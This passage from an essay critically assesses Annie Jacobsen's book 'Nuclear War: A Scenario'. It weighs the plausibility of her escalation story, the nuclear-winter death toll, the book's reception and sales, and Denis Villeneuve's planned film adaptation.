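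These cases are reassuring about false alarms on a quiet day, but the alarm in Jacobsen's scenario isn't quite false, because there really are missiles in the air. She contrasts Petrov with her own commander, who believes his screen, and she has a point. Petrov saw a few missiles on an otherwise uneventful night, while her officer sees a mass launch just after a nuclear attack on California. Most of Petrov's reasons for doubt are gone, so the rule about waiting for an explosion is almost the only thing left to prevent retaliation.

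### The missing phone call

Lawrence Freedman, the British historian of nuclear strategy, objects that the scenario also requires Washington to fail to reach Moscow. The failure has to last a long time, since the secretary of defense wants to call at around minute 10, the United States launches its Minuteman missiles at about minute 24, and Russia doesn't fire until about minute 45. A call from the vice chairman does get through, but the Russian general who takes it learns that the United States has been attacked, complains about protocol and hangs up.

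Jacobsen's best evidence that the Russians might not answer a call comes from November 2022, when a missile landed in Poland and early reports said it was Russian. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told reporters that he had not been able to reach his Russian counterpart. Jacobsen told 80,000 Hours that 24 or 36 hours had passed by then. The episode shows that a senior Russian officer may not come to the phone. But nobody in Moscow thought Russia was under attack that day, and there was little to gain from taking an awkward call. A general who believed that hundreds of missiles were coming would have a strong reason to answer.

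She is more convincing when she says that a call might not help. Relations between the two countries are terrible, and the American president would be asking the Russian president to take his word that 50 missiles were only flying over Russia. But the Russian president could send the preliminary command and wait to see where the missiles came down, without having to trust him. Waiting would put his silos at great risk, but not his submarines at sea.

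### Whether a nuclear war can stay small

Jacobsen argues more broadly that the route hardly matters, because every nuclear war becomes a general one. Her main evidence is Proud Prophet, a two-week war game that the Pentagon ran in 1983 with senior officials taking part. The government has released the record with, by her estimate, 98 per cent of it blacked out, but the release allowed one participant, Paul Bracken of Yale, to write about the game. Jacobsen told 80,000 Hours that, according to Bracken, the war ended in nuclear apocalypse however it began, with or without NATO or China, and that everyone went home depressed.

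The game deserves attention because the players were unusually senior and didn't like what they found. But Americans played the Soviet side, with the plans and assumptions of 1983. However many games end with limited strikes running out of control, they can prove only that this is possible, not that it is inevitable.

Warrior Maven disputes Jacobsen's depiction of the American response as automatic, set by requirements adopted in advance that leave officials little leeway. Peter Huessy makes a similar objection about launch on warning. If they are right, escalation depends on what people decide, and players in other war games have chosen differently. Reid Pauly, in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), studied records of declassified American games and found that elite players were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons at all. In *The Bomb* (2020), the journalist Fred Kaplan describes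 an Obama-era game in which Russia fires one small nuclear weapon during a war in the Baltic. One group of officials responded with conventional forces. A more senior group, facing the same scenario, chose a nuclear strike on Belarus, which had nothing to do with the attack. Kaplan's example is not reassuring, but neither group went straight to general war.

The Pentagon is now planning on the assumption that a nuclear war might be limited. It announced a review of nuclear strategy in March 2026, and in August Elbridge Colby, the official in charge, described its aims at a conference in Omaha. Colby wants limited options that might manage escalation without "getting us into an inexorable spiral", and he rejected any plan that amounts to "we blow up the world" (Liang, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, 2026). He said he feared a mass attack on the United States less than he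 feared a regional war in which someone uses a nuclear weapon locally (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say*, 2026).

The review may also weaken the case for a strike as large as the book's, whose 82 warheads follow from damage limitation. Colby reportedly wants to give damage limitation less emphasis without necessarily dropping it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). But the public discussion has been about Russia and China, so plans for North Korea may not change.

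None of this shows that limited nuclear war would work. Officials want smaller options partly because the large ones are so awful that a president might refuse to use them, but having smaller ones could make such a war easier to start. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands STRATCOM, says more regional weapons would instead make an adversary less willing to use nuclear weapons first. No two countries have ever fired nuclear weapons at each other, so there is no record to support either view. Jacobsen is right that escalation would be very hard to stop, but one heavily censored war game is not enough evidence for her "almost certainly".

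### Where the five billion deaths come from

Jacobsen's death toll matches a 2022 study in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia and colleagues, including Brian Toon, whom she interviewed about nuclear winter. They modelled six wars of different sizes. In the largest, the United States and Russia, with their allies, fight using 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each. The war kills about 360 million people directly and puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. By the end of the second year, there is no food for 5.3 billion people.

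In the calculation, burning cities produce black soot, and the heat of the largest fires carries some of it towards the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out. Sunlight warms the soot, which makes it rise further. It spreads around the world within weeks and blocks sunlight for years, cooling the surface and reducing rainfall. The researchers use models of crops and fisheries to estimate how many calories the world could still produce under these conditions. In the largest case, world calorie production from the main crops falls by about 90 per cent within a few years. The researchers then divide each country's remaining food among as many people as it could keep alive, and count everyone else as dead.

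They assume that international trade stops and that farmers don't switch to hardier crops, both of which raise the toll. But they leave out the loss of fuel, fertiliser and electricity, which would raise it further.

Scientists disagree most about how much soot would rise. In 2018 Jon Reisner's team at the Los Alamos laboratory simulated a small war between India and Pakistan and found that little of the soot got high enough to last. Alan Robock, Toon and others replied that the simulated city contained too little to burn and that the simulation stopped too soon. In 2020 a group at the Livermore laboratory found that the outcome depended heavily on how much fuel each square metre of city held. Evidence from real fires is mixed. Smoke from the burning Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991 mostly stayed low, but smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 warmed in the sun and climbed to about 23 kilometres.

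The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the whole sequence in 2025 at Congress's request. They found large uncertainties at every stage, including what the weapons would hit, how much would burn and how high the smoke would go. They called for better models and gave no death toll of their own.

The toll falls more slowly than the amount of soot, though. In the study's next-largest case, 47 million tonnes of soot leave about 2.5 billion people without food, so cutting the soot by more than two-thirds only halves the toll. With 16 million tonnes, the toll is still over 900 million.

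Jacobsen's war also differs somewhat from the one in the study. Russia's missiles and the whole American ready force carry about 3,000 warheads, compared with 4,400 in the study. Many of the warheads in her scenario are more powerful, but some would fall on missile silos in open farmland, where there is little to burn. Five billion deaths is a defensible estimate for a very large war fought mostly against cities, if most of the soot rises as Toon's group expects. For the war in the book, it is closer to a worst case than to a central estimate.

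### Multiplying the steps

The story between the order to retaliate and the end of the world can be divided into five steps: the president sends missiles over Russia, the Russians take them for an attack on themselves, Washington fails to convince Moscow otherwise in time, Moscow fires everything before a single warhead has landed, and the United States replies in full. If each step had an even chance once the one before it had happened, the chance of all five would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. These odds are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

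½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/32, or about 3 per cent

This 3 per cent applies only after North Korea has attacked and the president has decided to answer with nuclear weapons. It does not measure the total risk of nuclear war, because a general war could also grow out of fighting between Russia and NATO, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or a false alarm during a crisis.

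## Sales, reviews and the planned film

The book sold well despite such doubts. It came out on 26 March 2024, entered the *New York Times* list for combined print and e-book non-fiction at number 9 on 14 April, and peaked at number 4 a week later. It spent twelve weeks in the top 15. It has appeared in fourteen languages and was also a bestseller in Germany. Penguin Random House, the American publisher, advertises it with praise from eleven newspapers, magazines and other organisations but gives no sales figure. Bestseller lists only rank books against one another, so it's hard to say how many copies it has sold.

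The book was shortlisted in 2024 for the Baillie Gifford Prize, Britain's best-known award for non-fiction, but lost to Richard Flanagan's *Question 7*, a memoir that is partly about the Hiroshima bomb. It was also shortlisted for the Dayton Literary Peace Prize, an American award, in 2025, but did not win.

### The writing

Reviewers mostly agree that the book is hard to put down, but they disagree about whether it is well written. Simon Bennett, in the *Journal of Intelligence, Conflict, and Warfare*, thought only Jacobsen could "trap the reader into learning about the end of us in one sitting". His main complaint was that she repeats facts about how destructive the weapons are. Steven Poole wrote in the *Telegraph* that the style seemed meant for people who find Dan Brown's novels too sophisticated, and he disliked the many one-sentence paragraphs. The publisher quotes Kirkus Reviews's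 description of the book as "an urgent warning guaranteed to cause nightmares", but omits its opinion that Jonathan Schell's 1982 book on the same subject, *The Fate of the Earth*, was better written.

Some reviewers seem to disagree about the book's tone. Andrew Stewart, writing in *CHACR Critique* for the British Army's research centre, found the account "often distinctly unemotional", while Lawrence Freedman called the plot "overheated". They may have had different passages in mind. Jacobsen writes the command-post scenes in a clipped, procedural way, with times and distances, and then describes at length what the bombs do to bodies. Mike Riggs, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, picks out a passage in which elephants, gorillas and tigers at the National Zoo writhe in their cages with their hair on fire. He calls the book "disaster porn", but also thinks it a fantastic example of the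 genre.

Riggs's more serious objection is to Jacobsen's method of piecing a story together from many interviews. In *Area 51* (2011) she endorsed a theory that the object that crashed near Roswell, New Mexico, in 1947 was a Soviet flying saucer. According to the theory, Stalin had filled it with surgically altered teenagers, with help from the Auschwitz doctor Josef Mengele, to frighten Americans. The historian Richard Rhodes called that book an "adequate if error-ridden job". Her endorsement of the theory counts against her judgement of sources, and is a reason to be careful with anything in *Nuclear War* that rests on one person's word, such as North Korea's pulse weapon. But most of the new book's technical claims are about missiles, radars and procedures that outsiders also study. Riggs calls her thesis unfalsifiable. That is true of the claim that a North Korean leader might one day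 go mad, but other claims, such as how often interceptors hit, can be checked.

### A warning without a remedy

Barry Gewen, in the *New York Times*, praised Jacobsen's research but thought that if she favoured abolishing nuclear weapons, she should have said so and explained how it could be done. Collina also noted that she offers no solutions, and proposed some. He would require the president to get the agreement of Congress, or some of its members, before launching a nuclear first strike. He would also retire the land-based missiles, or at least forbid missions that send them over a nuclear-armed country other than the target.

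The proposed rule about Congress wouldn't change the story, because the president in the book is retaliating, not striking first. A ban on overflight would remove the event that brings Russia into the war, and the United States would lose little, since submarines could reach the same targets. The ban, Collina's smallest proposal, would therefore do the most to stop this particular war, though it wouldn't help with a war that began between the United States and Russia.

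James Ragland, a retired Air Force officer, criticizes the book more broadly in a review for Air University Press. He thinks Jacobsen has written a worst case with little room for diplomacy, and that readers may believe a catastrophe is inevitable when it is preventable. She leaves out back channels between governments, the signals they send each other in a crisis, and most of the consultation between departments. She barely mentions extended deterrence, the United States' promise to protect allies such as Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries with its nuclear weapons. Ragland also wanted some discussion of policies such as "no first use", a promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

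The point about allies is a good one. South Korea appears mainly as a victim, losing up to 2.5 million people in the chemical attack, although its government would have more at stake than almost anyone in how Washington answered the North. Still, it's hard to see what Seoul could have done in the 23 minutes between the first launch and the American order. Allies and back channels matter most in the days before a war, so this is another objection to starting with a surprise attack. Ragland is less convincing when he says that existing procedures, though imperfect, are designed to prevent rash decisions. General Butler and Bruce Blair, who both knew those procedures from the inside, thought they pushed a president towards launching.

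Jacobsen left the remedies out on purpose. Collina quotes her as saying that she didn't want to leave her "lane as a journalist and as a storyteller" and become a policy expert. She told 80,000 Hours that she also wanted readers of every kind, from peace activists to Pentagon officials, to be able to talk to one another about the book. For the same reason, she gives her characters job titles instead of names and gives North Korea no political aims.

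She doesn't quite keep to this. She ends the book by declaring that the enemy was never North Korea, Russia or America, and that "it was the nuclear weapons that were the enemy of us all". Peter Huessy, the critic from the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, thought "Disarmament Propaganda" would have been a more accurate subtitle. He and Gewen, from opposite sides, both complain that Jacobsen's ending points towards abolition but she never makes the case for it, so readers can't weigh the argument.

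Jacobsen's favourite word for American nuclear doctrine is "madness". In Conversations with Tyler's *Annie Jacobsen on Nuclear War, Intelligence Operations, and Conspiracy Realities*, the economist Tyler Cowen, who liked the book a great deal, replies that life is full of different kinds of madness and that the question is which kind does the least harm. Everyone in the debate agrees that a general nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but they disagree about whether smaller arsenals, or none, would make one less likely, because the weapons that would destroy the world may also have kept the great powers from fighting. Describing the war in more detail, however well, doesn't settle that disagreement.

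### Who has read it, and what they did next

Campaigners quickly took up the book. In April 2024 Jacobsen gave a keynote speech at a conference in Brussels, where she spoke to members of the European Parliament and doctors from International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Carlos Umaña, a co-president of that group, gave a copy to Pope Francis in May. She later joined a panel at a meeting of the countries that have signed up to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, none of which has nuclear weapons. In October 2025 she and Charles Moore, the retired general who had read her drafts, discussed the book with students at Vanderbilt University.

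The evidence that the book influenced people in power is weaker. Craig Fugate, the former head of FEMA, endorsed it, but he is also one of its sources. Jacobsen said on the *School of War* podcast that Donald Trump had acknowledged reading it, but that report is second-hand and doesn't show that the book affected his decisions. His administration's 2026 nuclear review sought limited options, which runs against the book's argument.

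Military readers have taken the book seriously as a way to start a discussion. Stewart thought an army that wants to be more lethal should remember that its success on the battlefield might provoke an irrational nuclear response. He also suspected that the book had made less of an impression in Britain than in the United States. But it was still getting attention from specialists almost 21 months after it came out, when the *RUSI Journal*, the journal of a British defence institute, published *Book Review* by Lissy (2025).

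Jacobsen hopes for an effect like that of *The Day After*, the 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. She says that Ronald Reagan was "an absolute nuclear hawk" until the film left him "greatly depressed", which led him to reach out to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David on 10 October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it had left him depressed. In the same entry he wrote that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. The entry hardly shows a change of mind, since he had already said in a radio address in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Gorbachev came to power only in March 1985, 17 months after the screening, and the arms treaty the two men signed in 1987 owed a great deal to Gorbachev's willingness to make concessions. The film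 probably deepened a fear that Reagan already had, but it is much harder to show whether it changed what he did.

No president has described being moved by Jacobsen's book, and no one has connected a change in policy to it. Around 100 million Americans watched the film *The Day After* on a single evening and could talk about it the next day, which no book can match. Stewart, who remembered that film and its British counterpart *Threads* from the last decade of the Cold War, expected a screen version of Jacobsen's warning to reach a far larger audience.

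Riggs doubts that any of this matters, since an ordinary reader can no more affect nuclear proliferation than stop tectonic plates. He hopes instead that the leaders of the nuclear powers will read the book and be horrified. He seems too pessimistic about the public. Large protest movements in the early 1980s pressed Western governments to negotiate, and politicians paid attention. But Riggs is right that a frightened reader who finishes *Nuclear War* has no obvious next step, because Jacobsen chose to leave policy to others.

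### Denis Villeneuve's adaptation

In April 2024, as the book reached the bestseller lists, the production company Legendary Entertainment optioned it. An option gives a company the exclusive right to develop a film for a period, without obliging it to make one. JoBlo, a film news site, repeated a report by the trade publication Deadline that the deal was worth $500,000 against $1.5 million. Under such terms, the company usually pays the smaller sum first, and that sum counts towards the larger one if the film goes ahead.

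Denis Villeneuve, who had just released *Dune: Part Two* with Legendary, was attached from the start, but Legendary's announcement left his role open. According to TheWrap's *‘Dune’ Director Denis Villeneuve Reteams With Legendary on ‘Nuclear War’*, he might produce, adapt or direct the film, or do some combination of the three. Deadline, which broke the story, called the film a "potential reteam" and expected him to take it on after the third *Dune* film. World of Reel went further, describing him as "set to direct". His producing partner, Tanya Lapointe, would also take part.

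In June 2025 Amazon, which controls the James Bond series through its MGM studio, announced that Villeneuve would direct the next Bond film, with Lapointe as executive producer. This left it unclear for more than a year whether he still meant to make *Nuclear War*.

Jacobsen said in November on the podcast *Escape Hatch* that she had spoken to Villeneuve a few months earlier, and that he planned to direct *Nuclear War* once he had finished with Bond. Krajewski (2026) reports her remarks in *Po perfekcyjnej trylogii science fiction i nowym Bondzie, ten reżyser nakręci film*, an article for the Polish site gram.pl. Her account of this private conversation is good evidence of his intentions at the time, but it doesn't commit Legendary to anything.

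Villeneuve's other films make an early release almost impossible. *Dune: Part Three* opens on 18 December 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Denis Villeneuve says he considered moving Dune* (2026). The studio didn't confirm Robert Pattinson as the lead in the Bond film until mid-November, according to ABC News' *Robert Pattinson is the new James Bond* (2026). Krajewski expects Bond to start shooting in 2027 and open around November 2028, so *Nuclear War* could start shooting in 2029 and reach cinemas in 2030 at the earliest. The 2027 release date that still circulates online can't be right if Villeneuve directs the film after Bond.

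Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite* (2025) covers nearly the same subject. American officials have less than 20 minutes to respond to a single missile heading for Chicago, and the film shows those minutes three times from different points of view. Nobody learns who fired the missile, and the film ends before revealing the president's decision. Jacobsen names the attacker at once and follows the decision through to the end of civilisation. The film avoids most of the objections to her plot because it doesn't have to explain why North Korea would attack or why Russia would join in. But it also can't show how a small nuclear war might grow, which is what Jacobsen most wants people to understand.

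Two specialists, Scott LaFoy and Jeffrey Lewis, disagreed about Bigelow's film in *A Pod of Dynamite*, an episode of the *Arms Control Wonk* podcast (Lewis and LaFoy, 2025). LaFoy admired its care over technical details, down to the posters on the wall at the Alaskan interceptor base. Lewis, who wrote *The 2020 Commission Report*, thought it "ideologically incoherent" and likely to be misread in ways its director wouldn't like. LaFoy agreed about the misreading, and expected it to be the film people would think of for years whenever missile defence came up. Villeneuve's film could be misread in the same way, since viewers who see interceptors fail could conclude that the country needs better interceptors, or that it needs fewer nuclear weapons.

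Jacobsen used the format again in *Biological War: A Scenario*, published in summer 2026, which follows the seconds, hours and days after the release of a microscopic weapon. Penguin Random House calls it an instant *New York Times* bestseller. The television producer Patrick Macmanus bought the rights and plans to make a series with Jacobsen, although no broadcaster had signed up when the book came out. In Gizmodo's *Annie Jacobsen’s ‘Biological War’ Is Coming to TV*, he says the story goes from a routine day to the end of the world in six days, but the series will also show people protecting one another and rebuilding.
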